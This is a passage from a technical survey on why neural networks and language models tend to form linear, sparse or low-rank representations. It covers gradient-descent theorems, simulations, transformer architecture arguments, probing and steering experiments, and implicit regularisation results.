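In a real model the embeddings change too. The simplest version has two vectors, p and q, and the loss L = exp(−p·q). A gradient step of size η gives

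p + ηLq and q + ηLp.

Each gradient step therefore multiplies the sum p + q by 1 + ηL and the difference p − q by 1 − ηL. The sum keeps its direction and grows without limit while the difference shrinks, so p and q end up pointing the same way unless p = −q at the start.

Theorem 5 of Jiang and colleagues extends this result to the gender problem, with a, b and all the difference vectors trained together. It assumes that these vectors start out perpendicular to each other and equal in length, which is nearly true of random vectors in many dimensions. By symmetry, every pair of words then has the same loss at every step, and gradient descent adds the same multiple of a − b to every difference vector. The difference vectors become parallel to each other and to a − b, so the shift that makes a context female becomes parallel to the shift that turns "king" into "queen".

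The training objective does not fix the angles between concepts, but gradient descent can affect them. Its result depends on the choice of coordinates, because each step adds one vector directly to another. When two concepts are unconnected in the network of concepts, correct prediction already makes the embedding shift of one perpendicular to the unembedding difference of the other. If each concept's embedding and unembedding directions are also parallel, the unembedding directions of the two concepts must be perpendicular in the ordinary sense.

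### From the subproblem to a whole model

Both theorems concern a loss with two contexts, which reveal only gender. Jiang and colleagues argue that this part of next-token prediction matters most for direction, since vectors must keep growing to bring a probability closer to zero but not to match a moderate one. However, other contexts also give some words zero probability. A context that reveals the next word is royal and female pushes "queen" away from "king" but gives no information about how to separate "man" from "woman", since both are impossible. Separating the two pairs is then no longer the same classification problem, so the proof doesn't apply.

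Jiang and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with three concepts. If the model learns only the contexts that concern the first two, the second concept's direction depends on the first concept's value. More varied contexts can separate the two concepts, but the evidence for this is from simulations rather than a theorem.

The simulations used randomly generated dependencies among three to seven concepts, with a model trained on all combinations of known and unknown values. With seven concepts there are 128 tokens and 2,187 kinds of context. The vectors had as many dimensions as there were concepts. The table gives the mean cosines after training.

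| Concepts | Among unembedding differences | Among embedding differences | Between the two kinds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.982 | 0.980 |
| 4 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.973 |
| 5 | 0.988 | 0.981 | 0.984 |
| 6 | 0.997 | 0.985 | 0.990 |
| 7 | 0.995 | 0.972 | 0.981 |

If the vectors keep growing, these values are compatible with the earlier example, where most royal figures are men and correct prediction rules out an exact gender direction. In contexts that leave gender open, the two difference vectors must give log-odds that differ by a fixed amount. But their common component grows without limit, so their cosine can approach 1 even though they never become exactly parallel.

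The pattern held under several changes to the simulation. With Adam instead of plain stochastic gradient descent, the cosines among unembedding differences ranged from 0.910 to 0.996. Vectors with fewer dimensions than concepts were only slightly less aligned. Removing some of the tokens reduced alignment more. Real languages have no word for most combinations of concepts, and when the researchers left out combinations in a simulation with 12 concepts, the cosine among unembedding differences was still 0.896, but the cosine among embedding differences fell to 0.551.

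In LLaMA-2, the alignment between embeddings and unembeddings is much weaker. Jiang and colleagues used sentence pairs from the Winograd Schema, a common-sense reasoning test in which paired sentences differ by a word or two, such as "wide" and "narrow". They compared the difference between the two contexts' embeddings with the difference between the changed words' unembeddings. The average cosine was 0.042 for matching pairs and 0.011 for mismatched ones, and no pair exceeded 0.161. Matching pairs therefore show some alignment, but far less than the theorem's limit of 1. Results were similar for translation pairs, where the shift between French and Spanish passages resembled the unembedding directions for pairs of languages more than those for unrelated concepts.

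Part of the gap may come from how the simulated model stores its vectors. Its embeddings and unembeddings are lookup tables, in which each kind of context has its own vector that training can move freely. A transformer computes its embeddings with weights that all contexts share, so training can't move one embedding without affecting others. Jiang and colleagues take the absence of a network from their model as a sign that linearity does not depend on the architecture. Without a network, the model also has no middle layers, so the theorems don't apply to the layers that researchers usually probe.

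### Which words can follow which contexts

*Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) analyses all words and contexts together rather than one concept at a time. It splits the scores of a fully trained model into two parts. One part stays finite and gives the possible next words their correct frequencies. The other keeps growing and depends only on which words ever follow which contexts. Since the growing part eventually dominates, contexts that allow the same set of next words end up with aligned embeddings, even if the frequencies of those words differ greatly between contexts.

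Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, use this result to explain how concepts arise. They represent the training data as a matrix with a row for each word and a column for each context. An entry is 1 if the word ever follows the context in the data and 0 otherwise. They then subtract each column's average from its entries. A singular value decomposition breaks the resulting matrix into a sum of simple patterns, each with a weight (its singular value), a vector of word scores and a vector of context scores. In the limit of long training, and up to a rotation of the whole space, the vector learned for a word lists that word's scores on these patterns, each multiplied by the square root of the pattern's singular value.

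Consider a vocabulary of "king", "queen", "man" and "woman" and four contexts, which allow only the male words, only the female words, only the royal words and only the others. After centring, the matrix has two patterns of equal weight, one for gender and one for royalty. The solution places the words at the corners of a square:

king (1, 1), queen (−1, 1), man (1, −1), woman (−1, −1).

"King" minus "queen" and "man" minus "woman" both equal (2, 0), so the gender direction is exactly the same for both pairs. This would still hold if "king" appeared four times as often as "queen", because the matrix doesn't depend on word frequencies.

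Exceptions make the two gender differences less parallel. If we add a fifth context, "The hive had lost its", which allows only "queen", the cosine between them is about 0.53. If each of the four regular contexts comes in a hundred variants, so that the exception is one context in 401, the cosine is still only 0.93. This is because the square root shrinks large singular values more than small ones, which gives rare exceptions more influence than their number would suggest.

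The theory has considerable limits. Zhao and Thrampoulidis assume at least as many dimensions as words, but language models have far fewer dimensions. They approximate long gradient descent by the minimum of a loss with a vanishingly small penalty on the vectors. The centred matrix is a proxy for the growing part of the scores. Researchers have proved this proxy accurate only in symmetric cases and support it with experiments in others.

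The embeddings are again free vectors, which matters because most long contexts in a large body of text occur only once, so their columns contain a single 1. If every column had a single 1 and all words were equally common, the four words above would form a regular tetrahedron, in which the edge from "king" to "queen" is perpendicular to the edge from "man" to "woman". The parallel directions arise only if contexts share possible next words. A real network gives similar contexts similar embeddings because they pass through the same weights, and that part of the explanation is missing here.

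Experiments also suggest that the patterns are not human concepts. Zhao and Thrampoulidis built the matrix for 1,000 words and 10,000 contexts from children's stories, and again from Wikipedia text. Individual patterns, each a singular direction in the space, mostly had no clear meaning. But when the researchers grouped words by their combination of positive and negative scores on the strongest five to seven patterns, they found regions of the space that corresponded to past-tense verbs, proper names, months and numbers.

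Training learns the patterns with the largest singular values first. For a squared loss and small initial vectors, the theory predicts that a pattern appears fairly suddenly, after a time inversely proportional to its singular value. A two-layer transformer trained on short descriptions of organisms followed this order, although its loss was the usual cross-entropy. It distinguished animals from plants by the 20th pass through the data but learned narrower groups, such as animals that live in water, between the 40th and 200th passes.

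### Two shapes and two colours

The theorems of Jiang and colleagues describe the limit of long training, but real training stops at some point, and measured cosines often rise and fall before it does. In *How are linear representations learned?*, Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026) calculate the whole course of training for a very simple network. Its inputs belong to four equally common classes: red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles. The shape direction among red objects is the average representation of red squares minus that of red circles, and the direction among blue objects is defined the same way. The alignment score is the cosine between these two directions, so a score of 1 means that shape has the same direction for both colours.

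The score also predicts how well a probe transfers. If a researcher trains a shape probe on red objects and applies it to blue ones, the gap between the blue classes along the probe is proportional to the alignment. If perfect alignment would give about 2% errors, an alignment of 0.54 gives about 14% and an alignment of zero gives 50%, provided that the size of the blue difference and the spread of the data stay the same.

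Let p be +1 for squares and −1 for circles, and let q be +1 for red and −1 for blue. Any vector that depends only on shape and colour can be written as

m₀ + p·m₁ + q·m₂ + pq·m₃.

The shape difference at colour q is then 2(m₁ + q·m₃). The vector m₃ is the interaction, which makes the shape direction depend on colour. The noise ratio ν is the squared length of m₃ divided by that of m₁. Despite its name, it need not involve anything random. If m₁ and m₃ are perpendicular, the alignment is (1 − ν)/(1 + ν).

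The inputs have a noise ratio νₓ and the training targets have a noise ratio ν_y. The network multiplies the input by one weight matrix to form the representation and by a second matrix, the readout, to form the output. Yang and colleagues assume a squared loss with a penalty on the readout's weights, and a readout that is always the best one for the current representation. They also assume that the four components above are mutually perpendicular in the inputs, the targets and the initial representation. Each component then develops independently. If λ is its squared length in the representation, up to a constant, then

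dλ/dt = 2γbλ/(1 + γλ)²,

where b is the product of the component's strengths in the inputs and the targets, and γ is larger for a weaker penalty. The components keep growing because a longer representation lets the network use a smaller, less penalised readout. When λ is large, the equation gives λ ≈ 2√(bt/γ). The ratio of interaction to shape therefore approaches the square root of the ratio of their b's, and the final alignment is

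(1 − s)/(1 + s), with s = √(νₓν_y).

For νₓ = 0.36 and ν_y = 0.25, s is √0.09 = 0.3 and the final alignment is 0.7/1.3, or about 0.54. This is between the alignment of the inputs (0.47) and that of the targets (0.60). The network's initial weights don't affect this value, as long as both components start above zero.

The alignment is perfect only if the inputs or the targets have no interaction. Common classification tasks meet this condition when one output encodes shape and another encodes colour, because the targets then have no interaction (ν_y = 0). For these tasks, the law gives the same result that Wang, Johnston and Fusi proved earlier, that networks trained on such labels reach perfect alignment at the optimum.

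Next-token prediction gives a different result if every combination has its own token, as in the model of Jiang and colleagues. The target for a red square is then a 1 in one position and zeros in the other three. When these targets are split into the four components, the interaction is as strong as the shape part, so ν_y = 1. With νₓ = 0.36, the law gives a final alignment of 0.4/1.6 = 0.25, which is lower than in the raw inputs.

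This result doesn't contradict Theorem 4. The theorem's two contexts differ only in gender, so nothing in them can make the gender direction depend on royalty, and its exponential loss behaves differently from a squared loss. But the result does show that gradient descent does not always produce perfect alignment, since even a solvable linear network can end up well short of it when the contexts and targets contain interactions.

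### Near-perfect alignment that doesn't last

Early in training, the same network can be far more linear than at the end. While λ is small, it grows exponentially at rate 2γb. In the example, this rate is only 0.09 times as large for the interaction as for the shape component. By the time the shape component has grown a thousandfold, the interaction has less than doubled, so the noise ratio has fallen from 0.36 to about 0.0007 and the alignment is 0.999. Later, the shape component's growth slows, the interaction catches up, and the alignment falls toward 0.54.

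Yang and colleagues prove that the alignment's peak approaches 1 as the initial weights shrink (rich training). With very large initial weights (lazy training), the alignment never rises above its final value. Both results assume that νₓν_y is below 1 and that the alignment starts below its final value.

Smaller initial weights also make the phase of near-perfect alignment last longer, by an amount proportional to the logarithm of the factor by which the weights are reduced. When the initial weights are very small, the interaction in the example takes about 11 times as long as the shape component to reach a given size. A researcher who trains for a fixed time from small enough weights would see nearly perfect alignment and could easily mistake it for the end state.

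The assumption about the readout matters most in this early phase. Yang and colleagues compared their simplified training with ordinary gradient descent, in which the readout starts at zero and is also learned. The alignment peaked early in the simplified training and took a different early course in ordinary training, but the two were close later. In small image networks trained in the usual way on pictures of red and blue cubes and spheres, larger initial weights still lowered the peak alignment, as predicted. In a separate convolutional network, the alignment rose and fell, then levelled off well below 1.

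### Deeper networks

With more hidden layers, the targets gain influence over the last one. In a linear network with L hidden layers whose components grow equally in every layer, the final noise ratio of the last hidden layer is

νₓ^(1/(L+1)) · ν_y^(L/(L+1)).

One hidden layer gives the square root again. In the example with ratios of 0.36 and 0.25, the alignment rises from 0.54 with one hidden layer to 0.58 with four, and cannot exceed the targets' alignment of 0.60 at any depth. Adding layers raises the alignment here only because the targets are better aligned than the inputs. If the targets were worse aligned, as with one token per combination, adding layers would lower it.

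In the linear theory, alignment also rises or falls steadily through the layers, from its value at the inputs to its value at the last hidden layer. The small image networks showed the predicted rise both across layers and with total depth. Language models don't fit as well, because their clearest linear structure tends to appear in the middle layers, and under the theory alignment can't peak there.

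### What nonlinearities do to a direction

Practical networks apply a nonlinear function to each neuron's value. The most common simple choice is ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. ReLU can destroy a shared direction even with just two neurons, one computing p + q and the other p − q. Before ReLU, changing a circle into a square adds (2, 2) for either colour, so the alignment is 1. After ReLU, the same change adds (2, 0) for red objects and (0, 2) for blue ones, so the alignment is 0.

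Yang and colleagues prove a general version for infinitely wide two-layer networks with the same symmetry. Their proof covers ReLU, its "leaky" variants, which shrink negative values instead of removing them, and the S-shaped error function. For each of these nonlinearities, the alignment after it equals the alignment before it multiplied by a factor between 0 and 1, so at any given moment in training the nonlinearity cannot increase a positive alignment.

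Nonlinearities also change the final alignment. With the error function, the final alignment before the nonlinearity stays close to the linear law if the function is nearly linear over the relevant range and the penalty is weak. With ReLU, the alignment depends more on the inputs and less on the targets. Targets without any interaction guarantee perfect alignment in the linear network, but with ReLU they do so only if νₓ is at most 1. When νₓ is far above 1, the alignment approaches −1, so the shape directions for red and blue objects become nearly opposite. This calculation assumes that shape and colour are equally strong and that the targets and the initial representation are centred on zero.

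To test the attenuation law in large models, Yang and colleagues removed the nonlinearity from one block at a time, left the rest unchanged and measured the alignment just after that block. In DINOv3, an image model from Meta, this raised or preserved the alignment of the shape direction in all 24 layers. In Google's Gemma 4, they removed the nonlinearity from the last block and examined 18 pairs of languages, using 80 translated word pairs for each. The mean cosine between the word differences rose for all 18, from 0.207 to 0.242 on average. They also trained probes on half of the word pairs and tested them on the other half. Average accuracy rose from 94.4% to 95.3%, and only the French–Spanish probe got worse, by a small amount.

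The changes have the predicted sign but are small, and most of the misalignment in Gemma 4 remains without that nonlinearity. The mean cosine of 0.207 is far below the limit of 1 in Theorem 4, yet the probes were right about 94% of the time. Probes can be this accurate because they combine many word pairs, which largely averages out whatever is peculiar to each pair. But at this mean cosine, only about a fifth of the squared length of a single pair's difference lies along the direction that the pairs share, so steering the model with that difference alone would mostly add something else.

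## Does the architecture of a transformer require linear features?

A transformer's architecture is fixed before training, and many of the connections between its parts are linear. For each position in the text, the transformer keeps a vector called the residual stream, which starts as the embedding of the token at that position. Every layer adds its output to the stream, and the unembedding turns the final sum into token scores. The activations that researchers probe are usually the values of this stream between layers.

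Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the stream as a communication channel that does no processing of its own. A layer reads from it by multiplying it by a matrix, and writes to it by adding the product of another matrix. Attention layers move information between positions. Each of their heads computes how much weight Aᵢⱼ position i should give to position j, and adds this to the stream at position i:

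Σ Aᵢⱼ W_O W_V hⱼ, with the sum running over positions j.

The attention weights Aᵢⱼ depend nonlinearly on the text, but the head's value-output matrix W_O W_V is the same for every text. An MLP layer processes each position separately. It multiplies the residual stream at that position by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function to each of the resulting numbers (its neurons), and multiplies the result by a second matrix.

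Suppose an early layer adds a vector v to the residual stream whenever the text is in French. Unless a later layer cancels v, it stays in the stream, and a layer with reading matrix R receives Rv from it in every French context. If the early layer wrote "French" along a new direction in each context, one fixed matrix could not easily detect them all. Because a layer applies the same matrices in every context, a feature therefore seems to need the same direction in every context.

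### The invariant subspace theorem

Saurez, Lee and Har (2026), in *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, turn this argument into a theorem. They call a feature f "communicable" if it meets two conditions:

- At least two different contexts share a value of f.
- Some fixed weighting φ of the outputs of a linear map W gives a number that depends only on the value of f, in every context. W can be the unembedding or a value-output map.

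According to the theorem, every communicable feature f has a subspace, the same for all contexts, that contains the part of the activation relevant to f.

We can prove this by rewriting the number in the second condition, φ·Wh(c), as w·h(c), where h(c) is the activation in context c and w = Wᵀφ is the same in every context. If two contexts have the same value of f, they give the same number, so their activations differ only by a vector perpendicular to w. Every activation is the sum of a multiple of w, which determines the number, and a vector perpendicular to w, which has no effect on it. The line through w is therefore a subspace of the required kind.

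This conclusion follows almost entirely from the definition, because a communicable feature is one that a linear map can read, and a linear map reads a single number along a fixed vector. The theorem constrains the form of linearly read features, but it doesn't show that the features a network uses are communicable. The definition also requires more than most probing results show. "France" and "the country of the Eiffel Tower" would have to give exactly the same number, whereas a probe only needs both to fall on the right side of a threshold.

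The theorem doesn't supply a concept direction either. In the earlier example of red and blue squares and circles, suppose the activation is (p, pq), where p = ±1 is the shape and q = ±1 is the colour. Projecting onto w = (1, 0) gives the shape exactly for both colours, so shape is communicable. But changing a circle into a square adds (2, 2) to the activation of a red object and (2, −2) to that of a blue one. These shifts are perpendicular, so the alignment score is zero. In Garg and colleagues' terms, steering needs linear representation, and the theorem is only about linear accessibility.

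Saurez and colleagues also don't establish when the subspace is a single direction. They argue that K linearly separable values need at most K − 1 dimensions, so a yes-or-no feature needs only one, but a trained network may use more than it needs. Even weekdays represented as points on a circle would satisfy the theorem if the circle lay in a fixed plane.

Their measurements on language models are more informative than the theorem. They compared the vector for a word such as "France" with the average vector for descriptions of France that don't name it. In Meta's LLaMA 3 8B, the word's vector was more similar to those of its own descriptions than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of attention heads, across four datasets. Using only the words' vectors as directions, they assigned 84% of animals to the right one of six classes in the best head, but classified only 52% of emotional sentences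 correctly. Choosing the best head inflates these accuracies. The results suggest that shared directions are common in this model, but not that its architecture made them unavoidable.

### What an MLP layer can read

Two neurons are enough for a layer to use a feature that no linear probe can read from the stream. In the Othello network, the colour of a disc is the product pq, where p now stands for ownership and q for whose turn it is. Suppose the stream stores p and q along separate directions and has no direction for colour. One neuron computes ReLU(p + q), another computes ReLU(−p − q), and the layer adds the two and subtracts 1. The result is +1 when p and q agree and −1 when they differ, which is pq.

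The input to a neuron is always a linear function of the stream, so if every such function counts as a feature, linearity is true by definition. This is a problem for anyone who replies that the layer's real features are p and q, which do have directions.

Attention also has a nonlinear part. To set the weights Aᵢⱼ, a head takes the dot product of linear projections of two positions' activations, then applies softmax. Saurez and colleagues acknowledge that features used only to set these weights may fall outside their theorem.

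*Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* shows that a transformer's attention, normalisation and gated activations can all take the form A(x)·x, a matrix times the input. For a given text, the resulting linear system reproduces the model's output embedding with a relative error below 10⁻¹³. But A(x) changes with the input. Squaring a number is "linear" in the same sense, because x² is x times x. This form therefore doesn't require a feature to occupy the same subspace in different contexts.

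### Replacing the linear readout

If linear readouts make features linear, removing them should allow nonlinear features. Saurez and colleagues tested this with a two-layer transformer trained on division modulo 97. They replaced the linear unembedding with an MLP head and trained a linear probe on the same activations, without letting the probe influence the network. The network reached about 95% accuracy on held-out problems, but the probe reached only about 20%. Chance is about 1%, so some of the answer was linearly readable, but most of it was not.

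With other random seeds, the network arranged the numbers in a circular pattern, and the linear probe succeeded in exactly those runs. Gradient descent can therefore find a linearly readable solution without a linear head, but it doesn't do so reliably. The theorems of Jiang and colleagues assume a linear unembedding, so this result doesn't contradict them.

The last layer of an ordinary transformer can't fail in this way, because the unembedding is a linear readout. But after a middle layer, the later layers could do what the MLP head does. The experiment is therefore evidence that the architecture doesn't require linear features in the layers researchers usually probe.

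### Normalisation can create a linear feature

Most transformers also normalise the stream before each layer reads it. Layer normalisation subtracts the average of the entries, divides by their standard deviation, multiplies each entry by a learned factor and adds a learned constant. Elhage and colleagues mostly set this step aside because it is a fixed linear map plus a constant, apart from the division. Saurez and colleagues prove that layer normalisation turns one fixed feature direction into another, unless all the direction's entries are equal. But the divisor depends on the whole input, so a feature that the unembedding reads linearly after normalisation may not be linearly readable before it.

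For example, suppose that true statements have the activation (1, 0) and false ones have either (1, 2) or (1, −2). No linear classifier can separate them, because the true point lies halfway between the two false ones. Dividing each vector by its length leaves (1, 0) unchanged and moves the others to about (0.45, 0.89) and (0.45, −0.89), so a threshold on the first entry then separates true statements from false ones.

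Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, found this effect in a one-layer transformer. Its training sequences paired two subjects with attributes, which were either both correct or both random, so recognising a false first pair helped the model predict the second attribute. In the solution they analyse, a correct attribute partly cancels the contribution of its subject, so true pairs leave a shorter vector than false ones. They prove that in this solution a linear classifier can separate true from false at the first attribute only after normalisation. In a trained version with learned embeddings, a linear classifier did no better than chance before normalisation and succeeded after it.

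Ravfogel and colleagues present the model as a proof of concept and think large language models are unlikely to use the same mechanism. Still, the model shows that a network can store a feature as the length of a vector and read it linearly one step later. A probe on the unnormalised stream would miss such a feature.

### Sequences stored like an onion

A network with a linear output layer can solve its task almost perfectly without storing information linearly. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) trained networks to read up to nine random tokens, drawn from 30 symbols, and then repeat them. They used gated recurrent units, an older design that reads one token at a time and keeps everything it has read in a single state vector. The networks' output layer is a linear map followed by softmax,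 as in a transformer.

The smallest networks gave each token the same direction wherever it appeared in the sequence, and encoded its position by magnitude. The first token had the largest magnitude, and each later token had a smaller one. The output layer could identify only the token with the largest magnitude. The network then received that token as its next input and subtracted its vector, which let the output layer identify the next token. Csordás and colleagues compare this to peeling an onion.

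They tested the idea by editing tokens in the stored state and checking whether the network repeated the edited sequence. One method replaced a linear subspace assigned to each position, and another replaced a linear subspace assigned to each pair of neighbouring tokens. The third added the difference between two token vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the average accuracy over five runs.

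| Size of state | One subspace per position | One subspace per pair | Onion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

Lack of space probably explains the pattern. Separate directions for 30 tokens in nine positions would require 270 directions, while an onion representation needs only 30. How the network reads its state also matters, since networks of the same small size learned linear representations when they didn't receive their own outputs. Neither linear nor nonlinear probes decoded the whole sequence at once in the onion networks with 64 dimensions.

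Whether this counts as nonlinear depends on the definition. The successful edit adds a vector that depends only on the position and the two tokens, so the state behaves like a sum. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah calls a representation linear only if features combine by addition and scaling a feature's vector changes only its intensity. Onions meet the first condition but not the second, because rescaling a token's vector moves the token to another position.

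Csordás and colleagues did not look for onion representations in transformers. These representations are less necessary in a transformer, because attention can read from earlier positions instead of packing a sequence into one vector. They also suit only tasks that retrieve items in a fixed order. They are a counterexample to the strong linear representation hypothesis for neural networks in general, but weak evidence about language models.

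### Why are the middle layers more linear?

The main derivations of linearity apply to the last layer, but the studies that Lee and colleagues survey mostly find that probing and steering work best in earlier layers. For sentiment, both peak in the middle layers and then decline. In a 28-layer model, both worked best at layer 15 for a range of traits, including sycophancy and truthfulness. The nonlinear representations in the survey came most often from the last layer. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) reports that linear maps recover much of the hierarchy among concepts from the middle layers of four models.

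The difference in accuracy between layers can be small. Ravfogel and colleagues separated true from false statements in LLaMA 3 8B most accurately at layer 11, but their accuracy was above 95% at all middle and late layers.

Skean, Arefin and colleagues offer the most developed explanation in *Layer by Layer* (2025). They tested the layers of several kinds of language model on 32 tasks, such as classifying and clustering texts. The best layer was often near the middle and beat the last one by 2% to 16% on average. They argue that middle layers discard noise while keeping useful information, and that the last layer becomes too specialised in the training task. This explains why middle layers are more informative, but not why the information should be linear. Their main measure, matrix-based entropy, depends on how evenly the activations spread over different directions, so a feature on a curve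 could score the same as one on a straight line.

Another possible explanation for the rise and fall of many features is that layers near the end remove information that no later component uses. After the last layer, only the unembedding reads the stream, so the stream needs to contain only what affects the next token. Many components read the stream in the middle layers, including attention heads that carry its contents to later positions. Elhage and colleagues found neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which may delete information in this way. This explanation is a conjecture about where information is stored.

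The account can explain linearity as well only if storing features linearly has some advantage. Lee and colleagues mention a proposal that networks tend to use information that takes little computation to retrieve, but they call it largely speculative. The advantage might be less computation, as in the Othello example, where one neuron can respond to a feature that has its own direction, while recovering the product pq takes two neurons and a constant. If many layers use the same feature, storing it linearly saves each of them the extra computation. This could lead training to favour linear features, but it doesn't make them necessary, and some runs in the modular division experiment found a nonlinear solution.

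## Does gradient training prefer sparse or low-rank solutions?

Gradient descent often finds simpler solutions than the data require, which might explain why only a few features are active at once. But researchers use "sparse" and "simple" for several different properties:

- Sparse weights: most of a network's weights are zero.
- Low rank: a weight matrix, or a layer's activations over a whole dataset, use fewer independent directions than are available.
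- Sparse activity: few neurons or features are active on any one input.

Sparse dictionary learning assumes only that activity is sparse (a small k), and sparse weights don't guarantee that. A spam filter that checks only one word from a vocabulary of 10,000 has sparse weights, but if that word is "the", its only input is active in almost every message. A filter that gives some weight to all 10,000 words has dense weights, but its activity is sparse because a message contains only a few hundred of those words.

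### Two solutions to one equation

Infinitely many pairs of weights satisfy 2a + b = 2. The minimum-L2 solution is (0.8, 0.4), which has the smallest sum of squares. The minimum-L1 solution is (1, 0), which has the smallest sum of absolute values and sets one weight to zero. Ordinary gradient descent starting from zero ends at the minimum-L2 solution.

*Kernel and Rich Regimes in Overparametrized Models* (Woodworth, Gunasekar et al., 2020) studies a model in which each weight w is replaced by u² − v² and gradient descent trains u and v. This is a two-layer diagonal linear network, in which each hidden unit connects to only one input. It can express the same functions as a model that trains w directly, but it learns differently. If g is the slope of the loss with respect to w, then u changes at the rate −2gu and v at the rate 2gv. Because u and v each change in proportion to their own size,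 weights that are already large grow faster.

If u and v both start at α, it follows that

w = α²(eˢ − e⁻ˢ),

where s starts at zero and changes at the rate −4g. In the example, the slope for a is always twice the slope for b, so if b has the exponent s, a has the exponent 2s. Dividing one weight by the other gives

a/b = (e²ˢ − e⁻²ˢ)/(eˢ − e⁻ˢ) = eˢ + e⁻ˢ.

When α is large, a tiny s solves the equation, so the ratio stays near 2 and the solution is close to (0.8, 0.4). When α is small, s must be large, so the ratio grows and b becomes negligible.

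| Initial size α | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.800 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.394 |
| 0.1 | 0.952 | 0.097 |
| 0.01 | 0.995 | 0.010 |

Woodworth and colleagues prove the general version for any number of weights and data points. They assume a squared loss, infinitely small steps, the same starting value α for every u and v, and training that reaches a perfect fit. Among all perfect fits, training then finds the one that minimises

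Σ q(w/α²), with q(z) = 2 − √(4 + z²) + z·arcsinh(z/2).

For weights much smaller than α², q is proportional to the square of the weight, which gives the L2 solution. For weights much larger than α², q is nearly proportional to the weight's absolute value, which gives the L1 solution. Large initial weights correspond to lazy training and small ones to rich training.

The L1 solution can require extremely small initial weights. For 1.1a + b = 1.1, the minimum-L1 solution is again (1, 0), but b falls to 0.01 only when α is about 10⁻¹¹, because the two slopes are almost equal and a grows only slightly faster than b. Woodworth and colleagues show that the initial size that guarantees a nearly minimal L1 norm shrinks exponentially with the number of weights, although deeper versions of the network approach the L1 solution at larger initial sizes.

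Step size can also affect sparsity. *SGD with Large Step Sizes Learns Sparse Features* (Andriushchenko, Varre and colleagues, 2022) studies stochastic gradient descent, which computes each step from a random sample of the data. With large steps, the weights can jump from one side of a valley in the loss to the other, so the loss stops falling for a while. During this phase, the randomness of the steps pushes the network toward sparse predictors. In the paper's experiments, the longer this phase lasted, the sparser the learned representations were. The theoretical support comes from simple networks.

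The L1 bias helps when only a few inputs matter. If an output depends on r of D inputs, the L1 solution can generalise well from a number of examples proportional to r log D, while the L2 solution needs a number proportional to D. But the zero weights in the L1 solution belong to inputs that the output never depends on. A feature that matters in 1% of texts still needs a nonzero weight, so sparse weights do not imply a small k.

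### Strong patterns first

The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. A deep linear network multiplies its input by N matrices in sequence, W_N … W₂W₁. A single matrix could compute the same function, but the extra matrices change what gradient descent learns first.

Arora, Hu and colleagues (2019), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Matrix Factorization*, prove that each singular value σ of the product changes at the rate

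dσ/dt = N · σ^(2 − 2/N) · p,

where p measures how strongly the loss pushes that pattern to grow. They assume infinitely small steps and balanced initial weights, which means roughly that a pattern starts with the same strength in every layer. Each matrix then contributes a factor of σ^(1/N). The gradient for one matrix includes the factors from the other N − 1, and so does the effect of changing that matrix on the product. Together these give σ^(2 − 2/N), and the N matrices add up.

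Suppose two patterns start at 0.001, and the loss pushes one of them twice as hard as the other. If the patterns and pushes stay fixed, the weaker pattern has the following strength when the stronger one reaches 1:

| Number of matrices | Strength of the weaker pattern |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.032 |
| 3 | 0.006 |

The deeper networks are almost rank 1 at this point. In *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning* (2013), Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli had already found that the error of deep linear networks goes through long plateaus followed by rapid drops.

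If the data determine the whole matrix, the weaker pattern eventually reaches its correct strength too, so the low rank is temporary. The bias toward low rank can last if the data leave part of the matrix undetermined. Arora and colleagues tested this by training networks on some of the entries of a 100-by-100 matrix of rank 5 or 10 and measuring how well they predicted the rest. With few known entries, networks of three or four matrices did much better than networks of two.

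### Low rank with infinitely large weights

Gunasekar and colleagues had conjectured that such networks minimise the nuclear norm, the sum of the singular values, which would be the matrix counterpart of the L1 bias. But when few entries were known, Arora and colleagues found that networks reached a larger nuclear norm than necessary and a lower effective rank, a continuous measure of how many singular values carry much of the total.

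Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, prove that the two goals can conflict completely. Their example is a matrix with one missing entry, x:

| | Column 1 | Column 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | x | 1 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 |

The nuclear norm is smallest at x = 0, where both singular values are 1. At x = 100, the singular values are about 100 and 0.01, so the matrix has a large norm but is almost rank 1.

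Every perfect completion has determinant −1, but under the assumptions of Arora and colleagues, the determinant of the product matrix never changes sign during training. If it starts positive, the network can approach a perfect completion but never reach one. Let z be the network's value for the lower right entry, which has to approach zero. Because the determinant stays positive, xz must stay above the product of the other two entries, which approaches 1, so x has to grow roughly like 1/z. As the loss goes to zero, every norm of the matrix goes to infinity while its effective rank falls to 1.

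For common random initialisations, the determinant starts positive half the time. Razin and Cohen prove that the loss reaches zero in a special case with two matrices, and they observe the same in experiments with deeper networks. The example shows that a preference for small norms can't explain in general which solutions gradient descent favours. It doesn't prove that gradient descent always minimises rank, even in linear networks.

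### Weight decay and neural collapse

Most training also includes weight decay, which for plain gradient descent amounts to a penalty on the sum of squared weights. In a deep network, this penalty favours low rank. Súkeník, Lampert and Mondelli (2024), in *Neural Collapse versus Low-rank Bias*, explain this with a nearly linear network. The penalty for passing a pattern of strength σ through L matrices is smallest when the pattern has strength σ^(1/L) in each, which gives a total of L·σ^(2/L). A pattern of strength 0.01 therefore adds a ten-thousandth as much penalty as a pattern of strength 1 when there is one matrix, but about 40% as much when there are ten. With many matrices, the penalty is close to a fixed amount per pattern, so removing a weak pattern reduces it much more than shrinking the pattern would.

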